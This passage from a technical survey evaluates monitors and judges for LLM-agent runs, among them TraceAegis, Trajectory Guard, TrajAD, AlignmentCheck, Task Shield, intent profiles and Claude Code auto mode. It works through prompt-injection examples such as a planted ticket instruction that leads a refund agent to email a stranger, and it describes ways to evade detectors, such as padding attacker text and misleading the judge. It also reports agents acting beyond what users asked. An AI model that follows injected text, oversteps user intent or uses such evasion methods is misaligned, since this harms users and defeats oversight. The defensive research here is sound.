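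The method also relies on most programs having fixed code that makes system calls at fixed places. An agent has no such code to determine its next tool call. But in Yagubyan's repeated runs, agents mostly called tools in the same order when the request stayed the same, so the method might still work for an agent with a narrow job.

### TraceAegis adds a check on content

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns the order of tool calls and their normal contents from past runs. One of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments. The agent fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses a triage tool to find which departments suit the patient, and gets a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it needs checklists from orthopedics and psychiatry, which it can fetch in either order.

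To allow for this, the software sorts the tools into levels. The keyword tool is on level 1, the triage tool on level 2 and the departments on level 3. Tools on the same level can come in any order. The software then splits each run into units that move down through the levels. This patient's run gives two units, one ending in orthopedics and one in psychiatry. For each unit, a language model summarizes the past runs into a rule, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopedics.

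The software flags a new run if any of its units has never occurred before. If all of them have occurred before, a language model checks whether the run's content satisfies the rules.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the hospital agent and on one that submits purchase requests, with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence. The other half had a familiar sequence but the wrong content, such as a patient with back pain being sent to psychiatry. The results varied with the language model that wrote and checked the rules:

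| Measure | Hospital agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar sequences found, out of 150 | 140 to 143 | 150 |
| Familiar sequences with wrong content found, out of 150 | 137 to 149 | 64 to 130 |
| F1 with TraceAegis | 0.81 to 0.97 | 0.74 to 0.94 |
| F1 with the language model alone | 0.67 to 0.87 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

In the best hospital result, the precision of 0.967 means about ten false alarms for 289 correct ones.

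The middle row of the table, on familiar sequences with wrong content, matters most for run B. TraceAegis can catch the back pain error because symptoms map to departments in much the same way in every run, but the refund agent has no comparable mapping from tickets to email recipients. The instructions for the content check also count a call's conditions as met if just one item resembles an item in the rule, so that patients can mention extra symptoms. An email to any recipient might therefore pass because it has the usual refund summary attached.

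A technology company's internal security testers also tried TraceAegis on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 anomalies they had planted in the agent's sequences of calls. In one case, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. The paper gives no false alarm rate for this test. All three agents follow a set workflow, so they are more like sendmail than an agent that takes any request.

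### Trajectory Guard rebuilds the run

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses neural networks instead of explicit rules. It converts each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, compresses the run into 128 numbers, and a second network tries to rebuild the steps from those numbers. After training on 5,752 good runs, the networks can rebuild similar runs fairly accurately, so a large error suggests a run is unusual.

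The software also converts the task description into 128 numbers. During training, it adjusts the networks so that each task's numbers are closer to those of its own run than to those of other runs. It does both jobs at once by minimizing:

loss = task mismatch + 0.5 × rebuilding error

To create test anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good runs. For example, an agent looking up new music and a rock chart also closed the music app and opened a podcast app. Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.88 on one set of runs and 0.94 on another. Its advantage over language models is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while language models that judged the same runs through an online service took 557 to 735 milliseconds. One of those models had a slightly higher F1 overall, 0.95 against 0.92.

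The task description contributed more to Trajectory Guard's accuracy than the order of the steps did. F1 was 0.82 with only the task mismatch and 0.75 with only the rebuilding error. Much of the accuracy therefore depends on comparing the run with the user's request, and a SIEM may not have that request. F1 also falls as runs get longer, from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more.

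These anomalies are easier to spot than run B, because each contains a step with no place in the task. Advani acknowledges that relying on anomalies written by a language model risks circularity, and also tested two outside collections. Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from the security benchmark RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failures in systems with several agents. But neither collection included harmless runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The outside runs also used different tools from the training data, so harmless runs with those tools might have looked unusual too.

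### TrajAD locates the faulty step

An analyst who receives an alert on a run of 50 calls needs to know where to look. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to find the first faulty step in a run.

Their data consist of 31,742 good runs, each paired with a damaged copy. To make each copy, software introduced an error at one step, and a language model continued the run from there. Because the software chose the step, it could label the data automatically. The errors are faulty reasoning, wrong tool arguments, pointless loops, and carrying on after the task has become impossible or is already complete.

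On new runs of familiar tasks, TrajAD had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on faulty and good runs) of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training. The gap was much larger for locating the error, at 53.75% against 5.5%. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right step and roughly the right description of the error, because models could often guess the step number without identifying the problem.

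A further test left one of the five subject areas out of the training data. In that area, the macro-F1 for detecting faulty runs fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 83.1%, but localization of the faulty step fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. This suggests that the model had learned general signs of a faulty run but needs examples from an agent's own area to find the faulty step reliably.

None of these errors is an attack, so the results don't show whether TrajAD can detect one. TrajAD would probably flag the harmless run C for its repeated save command and miss run B, which has no loops or failed calls. But TrajAD reads tool results and the agent's stated reasoning, so a version trained on attacks might spot the instruction in the ticket.

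### Metadata against content

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how much of the record a detector needs. The main data come from RAS-Eval, which has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. The data include 605 harmless runs and 3,797 attacked ones, in a format that follows the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

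One version of the detector received only metadata: each call's tool name, the length of the response, and a hash of the arguments, which is a number computed so that identical arguments give the same result. The other version received embeddings that represent the content of the arguments and responses. Both used a neural network that links each call to its neighbours and to later calls that reuse its output.

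Zavrak also compared two ways of dividing the data. A random split puts runs of the same task in both the training set and the test set. A task-disjoint split tests the detector only on tasks that were absent from training. The AUROC scores were:

| What the detector received | Tasks unseen in training | Random split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 0.101 |

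The 0.640 score is an average over three data splits, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so metadata may have been little better than guessing. One table in the paper attributes this score to a different type of network. The refund agent's log provides even less information, because it has tool names but no response lengths or argument hashes. Zavrak notes that a firm may be able to use only the metadata version where privacy rules keep monitoring software from reading content.

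A simpler method did better than the neural networks. For each run, Zavrak took the average and the maximum of the content embeddings and passed them to tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The best ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.975 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.917 for the best network. That ensemble detected 93% of attacked runs and flagged 7% of harmless ones. Averages and maxima discard the order of the calls, so in these data the order added little information beyond the content. Forrest's method, by contrast, used the order and ignored the content.

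The tree ensembles reached only 0.76 to 0.78 on ATBench, which has shorter runs and more than 2,000 tools. A mixture of sources gave 0.986, but some of its harmless runs came from a different agent framework, and Zavrak warns that the detector may have recognized the source.

All of these detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as harmless runs. Zavrak also tried training a network first on unlabelled harmless runs, which a firm has in large numbers, and then on labelled runs. With 5% of the labels, this network had an AUROC of 0.556, against 0.707 for one that skipped the first stage. With all the labels, the two scored about the same. A firm may have no known attacks in its history, so it would have to stage some or take them from a benchmark.

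### Why shared tasks inflate scores

Suppose a dataset has 100 runs of an alarm-setting task, 90 of them attacked, and 100 runs of a database-query task, 10 of them attacked. A random split puts runs of both tasks in the training data, where a classifier can learn that runs with the alarm tool are usually attacked. It would then rank every alarm run as more likely to be attacked than every database run, whatever happened in them.

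If you pick one attacked run and one harmless run at random, the attacked run is an alarm run and the harmless one a database run 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The classifier ranks these pairs correctly. It ranks 1% of pairs in the wrong order and gives equal scores to the runs in the other 18%, which count as half right. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, even though the classifier can't distinguish an attacked alarm run from a harmless one. On a task with unfamiliar tools, its scores would be unrelated to whether a run was attacked, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

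Zavrak similarly attributes the gap in the real data to the classifier memorizing which tools go with which label, since different tasks use different tools. The hash probably offers another shortcut. If harmless runs of one task all open the same file, they share a hash, and the classifier can memorize that too.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that detectors do little worse on unseen tasks if those tasks use familiar tools. On AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic runs, a classifier that only counted tool calls had an AUROC of 0.777 on the usual split and 0.788 on unseen tasks. Tasks in the same subject area of the benchmark all share one set of tools. A firm testing a detector should therefore hold back some tools as well as some tasks.

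Unfamiliar tools worsened detection far more. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names at test time, the AUROC of a recurrent network fell from 0.936 to 0.674. Its false positive rate at a fixed threshold rose from 4.5% to 74%, so most harmless runs would have raised an alert. Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training helped a good deal. With all names hidden at test time, the network then had an AUROC of 0.794 and a false positive rate of at most 7%.

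### What the content scores measure

The 0.975 score on unseen tasks avoids the problem of shared tasks, but it doesn't show how well the detector would find harm in a run made entirely of legitimate calls. In 81.9% of Zavrak's attacked runs, the attacker changed both what the agent sent to a tool and what the tool returned. In 11.1%, only the tool's responses were falsified. In 7.2%, only the inputs changed, for example when the agent used a genuine tool to open the wrong file.

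In one test, a neural-network detector found only 37% of the runs with changed inputs, but 82% of those with falsified responses and 87% of those with both. The 37% figure comes from just 57 runs, so the true rate could be between about 25% and 50%.

Run B falls between the groups because the ticket includes text from the attacker and the email goes to the wrong address. An honest mistake about which firm audits the accounts would look most like a changed input, but the comparison is imperfect because an attacker caused every changed input in RAS-Eval. The study has no examples of an agent that misreads its own user or picks an unacceptable way to do what it was asked.

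The harmless runs also came from eight language models, while all the attacked runs came from one, GLM-4-Flash. If that model writes arguments in a recognizable way, the classifier may partly have learned to identify the model. Zavrak checked whether metadata could pick out GLM-4-Flash among the harmless runs and got an AUROC of 0.41, so apparently it couldn't. But Zavrak didn't run this check on content, which produced the high scores. A fair test would use harmless and attacked runs from the same model. RAS-Eval has at most 80 harmless runs from GLM-4-Flash, one per task, which Zavrak considers too few.

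A classifier can also learn how a benchmark's creators wrote the attacks. In AgentDojo, Abbasi and colleagues found five fixed phrases that appear in 99.6% of successfully attacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. Searching for those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998, slightly higher than that of the researchers' own classifier trained on the full text. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training runs and 5% of the attacked ones, apparently because the two kinds of run came from different templates.

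Such cues don't carry over to other data. Detectors trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, no better than guessing. The same methods reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo's own runs, so that benchmark isn't especially hard. An existing monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's request reached 0.93 without training on either benchmark.

An attacker may also be able to manipulate the cues. Attacked runs in AgentDrift tend to have short tool results, and the detectors used this as a cue. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the attacker's text, the share of attacks the recurrent network found fell from 68% to zero. Padding a support ticket is easy, but they didn't test whether the longer text would still fool an agent.

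### What a learned baseline needs

A learned baseline needs tasks that recur often. Sendmail handles every message with the same code, and in Forrest and colleagues' traces new patterns almost stopped appearing after about 3,000 system calls. The refund agent works through its queue many times a day, so a detector could learn what a usual run looks like. But the manager's request for an auditor's summary comes once a quarter. After two years, the detector would have only eight examples, perhaps from several versions of the agent.

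The past runs must also be free of attacks, as with any SIEM baseline. In Forrest's method, a single bad run in the training data can make an attack look normal, because the method records only whether a pair of calls has occurred, not how often. The tool order that TraceAegis learns has the same weakness, since new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove them. Its content rules are safer, because the language model that writes them is instructed to drop conditions that appear in only a few runs.

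Forrest and colleagues reduced this risk by generating their own messages instead of recording whatever passed through the mail server. A firm could similarly have its agent handle test requests in a closed copy of its systems, where outsiders can't file tickets. These runs would be cleaner than live ones but less varied, so the detector would probably raise more false alarms at first.

Finally, the baseline has to be updated as the agent changes. Forrest and colleagues tied each record to a particular software version and configuration, and made no provision for normal behaviour to change over time. Updates to an agent can make its past runs, like its account history, out of date. New tools alone can weaken a detector considerably. In the masking test by Abbasi and colleagues, the recurrent network no longer had an advantage over simpler detectors when about half the tool calls were unfamiliar.

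Waiting for live data after each update would leave the new version running without a detector trained on it. At a thousand runs a day, the refund agent would need more than a day to produce the 1,300 harmless runs that TraceAegis had for each of its test agents, and someone would have to check that none of them was an attack. If the firm has kept its test requests, it can rerun them on the new version and retrain the detector before the agent goes live. For a detector like Zavrak's, it would also have to rerun the staged attacks.

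## Judging a run against the request and the agent's purpose

A detector doesn't need past runs if it has a statement of what the current run is for. That statement can be the user's request or the firm's description of the agent's job. A language model usually compares the run with the statement, since ordinary software can't tell whether a database query helps to answer an auditor.

### AlignmentCheck: the latest action against the request

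*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, an experimental monitor from Meta. Whenever the agent chooses an action, a second language model receives the user's original goal, the earlier steps of the run, and the new action with the agent's stated reasoning. It returns a short explanation and a verdict of "True" if the agent is pursuing a goal the user didn't intend, or "False" otherwise.

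In one test, a user asks an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The judge returns False when the agent opens the first website and True when it then opens a site the user never mentioned.

The judge gives a verdict only on the latest action and uses the earlier steps as background. Under Meta's instructions, an action that relates to the goal without directly serving it doesn't count as misaligned, and the judge should answer False (not misaligned) when in doubt.

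The manager in run A asked for an email to the auditor, so the verdict there should be False. The clerk in run B never asked for an email to a stranger, but the email is about refunds and goes to someone with a ticket in the refund queue. A judge that follows the instructions literally could consider the email related to the clerk's request and return False. An injected request for payroll data would be easier to catch.

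In Meta's own test scenarios, AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick as judge detected over 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless scenarios. On recorded AgentDojo runs, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 2.9%. It also flagged about one in ten of the harmless runs that had completed their tasks, which lowered the completion rate from 47.7% to 43.1%.

### Task Shield: what each instruction contributes

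Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, check instructions as well as actions. Their software has a language model extract every instruction from each message. The user's instructions form a list of tasks t₁, …, tₙ. For any instruction or tool call e that comes from the agent or a tool, the model scores from 0 to 1 how much e contributes to each task, and the software adds up the scores:

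C(e) = c(e, t₁) + … + c(e, tₙ)

If the total is zero, e is misaligned. Task Shield then blocks the tool call, or warns the agent and reminds it of the user's tasks. In run B, Task Shield could stop the attack when the agent reads the planted line or later, when the agent tries to send the email.

Both chances depend on how the model interprets the clerk's request. Jia and colleagues allow for requests whose details come from a tool. If a user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", the items on the list count as part of the request. "Work through the refund queue" is similar because tickets are supposed to contain tasks for the agent. The model might give the planted line a score of 0.1 because it appears in a ticket, and any total above zero passes.

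The software's threshold is adjustable, but raising it could block useful intermediate steps. Adding up scores across tasks also makes the check more lenient when the user has asked for many things. For example, an instruction that scores 0.05 on each of ten tasks totals 0.5.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent completed 69.8% of its tasks under attack, up from 50.1%. Without attacks, completion rose from 69.1% to 73.2%, so the shield apparently did little harm to ordinary work. Jia and colleagues tested only one benchmark and one family of models, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the shield.

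AlignmentCheck and Task Shield both treat the user's request as authoritative, so the dishonest manager who sends the summary to a competitor would pass both checks.

### Microsoft's profile of the agent's purpose

Copty and colleagues instead test the user's request, along with everything the agent does, against three sources that the firm controls:

- Organizational intent (O) covers company policy, legal obligations and security rules.
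- Role intent (R) covers the responsibilities and limits of the job that the agent does.
- Developer intent (D) covers the agent's instructions, tools and expected workflows.

When the sources conflict, the order of precedence is O ≻ R ≻ D. A lower source can fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it can't permit what a higher one forbids. Suppose the developer lets the refund agent send summaries to outside auditors, but company policy bans sending customer data outside the firm. The policy takes precedence, and run A violates it. To allow the manager's email, the firm would have to add an exception to the policy.

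A language model turns the three sources into a profile with five parts. For the refund agent, the profile might be:

| Part | What it covers | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission and measures of success | Resolve refund tickets and report on refunds |
| Function | Permitted tasks and workflows | Answer customers; write refund summaries when a manager asks |
| Tools | Permitted tools and conditions on their use | Email outsiders only about their own tickets, or when a manager asks |
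| Data | Permitted sources and uses | Customer records may go only to that customer or the auditor |
| Boundary | Prohibited behaviour, and when to refuse or escalate | Never follow a ticket's instructions about other customers |

As before, C(aₜ, hₜ, P) is 1 if action aₜ, in context hₜ, is consistent with profile P, and 0 if it isn't. A run τ drifts if at least one step fails:

Drift(τ, P) ⇔ C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 0 for some step t

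All four steps of run A are consistent with this profile, because a manager asked for the summary and it went to the auditor. In run B, reading the tickets and looking up customers are also consistent, but writing the summary is not, because no manager asked for it. The email also violates the tool, data and boundary parts of the profile, though any one of these failures would be enough to make the run inconsistent with it.

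The two runs make the same tool calls, so the different verdicts come only from context. The judge has to know who made the request, where the instruction came from and who received the email. It also needs a precise profile, since a vague job description could reverse both verdicts.

An agent that reads a planted instruction in a ticket and ignores it has not drifted under this definition. A security team would still want to know about the ticket, so it would need a separate detector for attempted attacks.

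### Harm that shows only in the total

The definition tests each step separately, so it catches harm that appears only in the total across steps only if somebody has already written a constraint against it into the profile. The purchasing agent's third $90 purchase fails only if the profile contains the daily limit and the context contains the first two purchases. Otherwise every step passes, and the run counts as preserving intent even though the agent spent too much.

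The context must also cover the right period. If the agent makes each purchase in a separate run and the context starts empty each time, the judge can't apply a daily limit.

### What the Microsoft tests found

The first test used 887 synthetic requests to 35 simulated agents. The judge had to sort them into legitimate requests, harmless requests outside the agent's job, deliberate attempts to repurpose the agent, and explicit attacks. The judge's average F1 was 45% with the original policies and agent configuration, 79% with the profile, and 43% with neither.

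The gain therefore came from organizing existing information, which is encouraging because firms usually have such documents already. But the judge with the original documents scored only 8% on harmless requests outside the agent's job, which is surprisingly low for a strong model. Better instructions might have closed part of the gap. MAI-Thinking-1, which wrote the profiles, had also helped decide which synthetic requests to keep, so the requests may suit the way it interprets the policies.

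The second test used 10,536 AgentDojo runs, in which software checked whether the attacker's goal had actually come about. GPT-4o served as both agent and judge. All four judges received the user's request and the completed run:

| Judge | AUROC | Harmful runs found | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the agent | 0.843 | 70.1% | 65.3% | 11.5% |
| Raw agent configuration | 0.897 | 91.4% | 68.4% | 13.0% |
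| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 91.2% | 95.9% | 1.2% |
| Profile | 0.949 | 93.3% | 75.9% | 9.1% |

The last three columns use a threshold of 0.5. Copty and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but these can be estimated from the precision, the share of harmful runs found and the number of runs.

The profile-based judge has the best AUROC, but AlignmentCheck raised far fewer false alarms at this threshold and found almost as many harmful runs. These figures imply that AlignmentCheck scored the attacks it missed lower than nearly all the harmless runs, so lowering its threshold enough to catch them would cause a great many false alarms. The profile-based judge ranked the difficult cases better, but it needs a threshold higher than 0.5. Copty and colleagues report that its ROC curve is particularly strong at low false positive rates, but they give no numbers.

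The comparison has other weaknesses. AlignmentCheck normally answers only True or False, but Copty and colleagues modified it to give a score. Their profiles also included rules about how far to trust tool results and where a call's arguments may come from. Those rules help a judge recognize injections whatever the agent's purpose, so they may account for part of the improvement.

AgentDojo also provides little evidence about judging a run against the agent's purpose, since it covers only four agents and all its attacks are injections. It contains no dishonest users and no innocent requests outside the agent's job.

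### False positives on ordinary work

Of the 8,056 runs counted as harmless in the AgentDojo test, 7,959 were failed attacks and only 97 had no attack, so the false positive rates in the table mostly describe runs that contain an attacker's text. Even if a judge had flagged none of the 97 ordinary runs, its actual false positive rate on such runs could be as high as 3%.

*AgentTracer* (2026) describes a system that traces injected instructions to their source, and reports a test on 100 runs without any injection. The system compares each step with the user's intent, and this comparison wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%). If each error fell in a different run, 13% of the runs would have a false alarm. The comparison also flagged 25 steps that reviewers judged to be real departures from the task, so about two thirds of its flags were correct, although no attacker was involved.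 The system attributes a departure to an injection only when it can trace the departure to outside text, which should prevent some false reports of injection.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides the best evidence from real work. Claude Code is a coding agent, and auto mode uses a judge to approve or block its actions so that the user doesn't have to. A quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check rechecks what the first one blocked. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

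The second check also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These figures are a company's measurements of its own product.

Relying on people to approve commands may be worse, however. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their usual approval requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

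### Vague requests

If the manager writes only "send it to the auditor" and the firm has changed auditors, the request doesn't specify which auditor should get the email. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats such cases as a separate type of misalignment, at the interpretation level. Its test cases include agents that call a tool before they have the information they need.

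A judge needs a default for these cases. AlignmentCheck lets the action pass by default, so it would probably miss an email to last year's auditor. Anthropic's auto mode does the opposite, treating anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode blocks this because the job might belong to somebody else.

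The strict default seems right for actions that a firm can't undo, such as emails to people outside it, as long as the agent can go back and ask. But the judge still has to decide what the user agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger and then wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the judge's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

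Profiles can be vague or incomplete too. Copty and colleagues assume that the three sources are genuine, but not that they are complete or consistent. They used short written summaries of company policy, which are probably easier to turn into a profile than a real firm's policies, spread over many documents.

They also propose using the profile to rewrite unclear requests before the agent receives them. In a simulation, this raised the refusal rate for harmless requests outside the agent's job from 49% to 85%. But it also lowered the share of legitimate requests that the agent fully carried out from 97% to 91%.

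### Users who change their minds

Suppose the manager asks the agent to email the summary to the auditor, then writes, "Don't send it yet, I want to check it." Task Shield adds new instructions to its list but never removes old ones. If the agent sends the email anyway, Task Shield allows it because it still contributes to the first instruction.

AlignmentCheck may make the opposite mistake and treat an agent that correctly follows a changed request as having drifted, because it compares each action with the original goal. The judge also receives the earlier steps, which can include the user's later messages, but it then has to work out which message to compare the action with.

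Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found that agents are bad at following requests that change during a conversation. They gave eight models the same 125 tasks in two ways. The models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when a single message stated the task, but only 18% to 26% when it emerged from a conversation with many revisions and withdrawals.

Conversation length explains little of the drop in scores. In a control test, agents averaged 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in a long conversation without changes, and 0.469 in an equally long one with changes. The study tested agents, not monitors, but a judge that reads the same conversation probably has similar trouble.

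Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a second model that keeps a list of the user's current requirements. When the user withdraws a requirement, the model deletes it and any conclusions that depended on it. This raised an agent's average score from 0.367 to 0.467, and a perfect list raised it to 0.549. The agent could still read the old conversation in both cases, which may be why its score stayed well below 0.778. A judge might do better if it received only the current list, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

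An attacker can also pose as a user who has changed their mind. In one of Meta's tests, a shopping agent searches for a product and gets an empty result, followed by a sentence saying that the user wants to start over and see their saved apartments. The agent treats this as genuine, and all six judge models flagged its next action, though the smallest model's reason was about a different action.

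If the user had written that sentence, the agent would have been right to obey it. The judge can't determine from the wording whether the user wrote it, so it needs a reliable record of which messages came from the user. In Meta's test environment, even genuine user messages reach the agent as tool results, so the software would have to label them.

The person's original request can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. If the support agent asks a mailing agent to send the summary, the support agent's instruction becomes the mailing agent's "user request", and the email looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the first agent hands it over, when the judge can still compare it with what the person asked for.

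### Attacks on the judge

A judge that reads the stranger's ticket may be misled by the planted text, just as the agent was. Copty and colleagues' judge read the tool results in the AgentDojo test, but the attacks targeted the agent, so the test doesn't show how well the judge would resist text written to mislead it.

The simplest protection is to keep outside text away from the judge. Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend leaving direct tool results out of the judge's input and scanning everything else for known attack wording. Google uses a similar design for agents in Chrome, where a judge called the Alignment Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content.

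Designers disagree about whether the judge should see the agent's own reasoning. Meta includes it, because an agent will often state that it is transferring money on a website's instructions, which makes the attack obvious. Anthropic removes it, because an agent can also argue persuasively that a dangerous action is safe. When Anthropic gave its judge the agent's messages and the tool results, the judge got worse at catching actions that went too far. Because Anthropic added both at once, the result doesn't show which one caused the decline.

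In run B, the judge loses little by not reading the ticket, because the clerk's request doesn't cover sending a summary to a stranger, whatever the ticket contained. Ordinary replies are harder to judge. If a customer's ticket asks for an answer at a second email address, the judge can't tell whether the agent found that address in the ticket or invented it. Leaving out tool results also doesn't always keep the attacker's text from the judge, because the agent may copy that text into its next tool call.

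A safer way to give the judge more context is to have trusted software look up facts. After outside testers from Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the judge information such as whether a code repository was public or private. The miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. For the refund agent, the software could look up whether an address belongs to the current auditor.

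### Prompts that a SIEM may not store

Users put private information in prompts, so a firm may not be allowed to copy the prompts into a SIEM that many analysts can search. A clerk might mention a customer's illness, for example, to explain an urgent refund. But a judge without the request wrongly flags more actions. Of the versions Anthropic tested, the one that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Given only the refund agent's calls, such a judge would have little basis for treating the manager's email differently from the stranger's.

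A profile is easier to store because it describes the agent and contains nothing a user wrote. However, Copty and colleagues' judges also received the user's request, so their results don't show how well a profile works alone.

The firm could instead run the judge next to the agent, where the prompt already exists, and send the SIEM only the verdict and the delegation identifier. This keeps private text out of the SIEM, but an analyst who doubts a verdict can't check it. To allow such checks, the firm could keep the prompts for a limited time in a separate store and open them only for investigations. It could also store a short version of each request, such as "send refund summary to auditor", like the instructions that Task Shield extracts, though even a short version may contain a customer's name.

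Privacy limits can also make it harder for a firm to test its judge well. When Anthropic compared harm in real sessions with and without auto mode, it used only accounts whose owners had agreed to that use of their data. Those users may not be typical, and a firm that lets employees opt out would have the same problem when it tunes a judge on employees' requests.

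## From a score to an alarm

To turn scores into alarms, a firm has to choose a threshold. At any useful threshold, the detector will flag some harmless runs, and harmless runs far outnumber harmful ones. Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that this imbalance can make a seemingly accurate detector almost useless, and the same arithmetic applies to agents.

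### Two hundred false alarms for one harmful run

Suppose a large firm's agents do 10,000 runs a day and one is harmful. A detector catches 95% of harmful runs and has a false positive rate of 2%, which would be a good result on most benchmarks. On an average day it raises 0.95 correct alarms and 9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false ones, so only about 0.5% of its alarms are correct.

Bayes' theorem gives the general formula. Let H mean that a run is harmful and A that the detector raises an alarm:

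P(H | A) = P(H) × P(A | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(A | H) + P(not H) × P(A | not H)]

For this firm, the share of correct alarms is 0.0001 × 0.95 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0047. For half the alarms to be correct, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01%, or one false alarm a day. Catching every harmful run would raise the share of correct alarms only from 0.47% to 0.50%.

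Axelsson's example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means a third of its alarms are false. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring such alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of control rooms at sites such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

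A larger share of alarms is correct when harmful runs are more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors that predict harmful behaviour, assumes a base rate of 8%, an estimate of how many user requests to language models are malicious. With 800 harmful runs out of 10,000, the same detector would raise 760 correct alarms and 184 false ones, so 81% of its alarms would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that malicious requests are only a rough stand-in for harmful behaviour by the model. A firm can't easily measure its own base rate, because it knows only about the harmful runs it has found.

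A detector whose alarms are right 0.5% of the time still narrows the search from 10,000 runs a day to about 200. At five minutes each, reviewing those runs would take about 17 hours a day, which a firm might accept for an agent that makes large payments but probably not for one that answers refund tickets.

### Published false positive rates

Zavrak describes a study as classifying 35,000 synthetic OpenTelemetry traces with a false positive rate of 66.7%. In that study, *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) used those traces to help train a language model, then tested it on only 30 hand-labelled traces. The 66.7% comes from the model misclassifying 10 of the 15 harmless traces as malicious. With so few traces, the true rate could be between about 42% and 85%.

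The model labelled the other five harmless traces "suspicious". It labelled nine of the 15 malicious traces correctly and the other six "suspicious", so it did no better than guessing. One false alarm was for an agent that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed a report, much like run A. The results didn't change after Del Rosario told the model that most company workflows are harmless and gave it almost the same workflow as a harmless example.

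Del Rosario blames the training data, which he estimates was 90% about attacks. That estimate looks too high, since nearly a quarter of the examples come from datasets on helpfulness and factual accuracy. He hasn't yet tested his explanation by retraining the model on balanced data.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark on when to intervene in an agent's run, reports better results for a language model judge. It found 95.4% of harmful runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. *StepShield* calculates that 60% of the judge's alarms would be right at "realistic base rates", by which it means 8.1% of runs. The table shows how this judge and several other detectors would do with one harmful run in 10,000:

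| Detector | Harmful runs found | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck, in Microsoft's test | 91% | 1.2% | 120 | 0.8% |
| Trajectory Guard, on synthetic errors | 91% | about 5% | about 500 | 0.2% |
| Judge in *StepShield* | 95% | 5.6% | 560 | 0.2% |
| Zavrak's best tree ensemble | 93% | 7.1% | 710 | 0.1% |
| Del Rosario's model | 60% | 66.7% | 6,670 | 0.01% |

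The first two false positive rates are estimates from published precision and recall. All five detectors might do better with a stricter threshold, but they would then miss more harmful runs.

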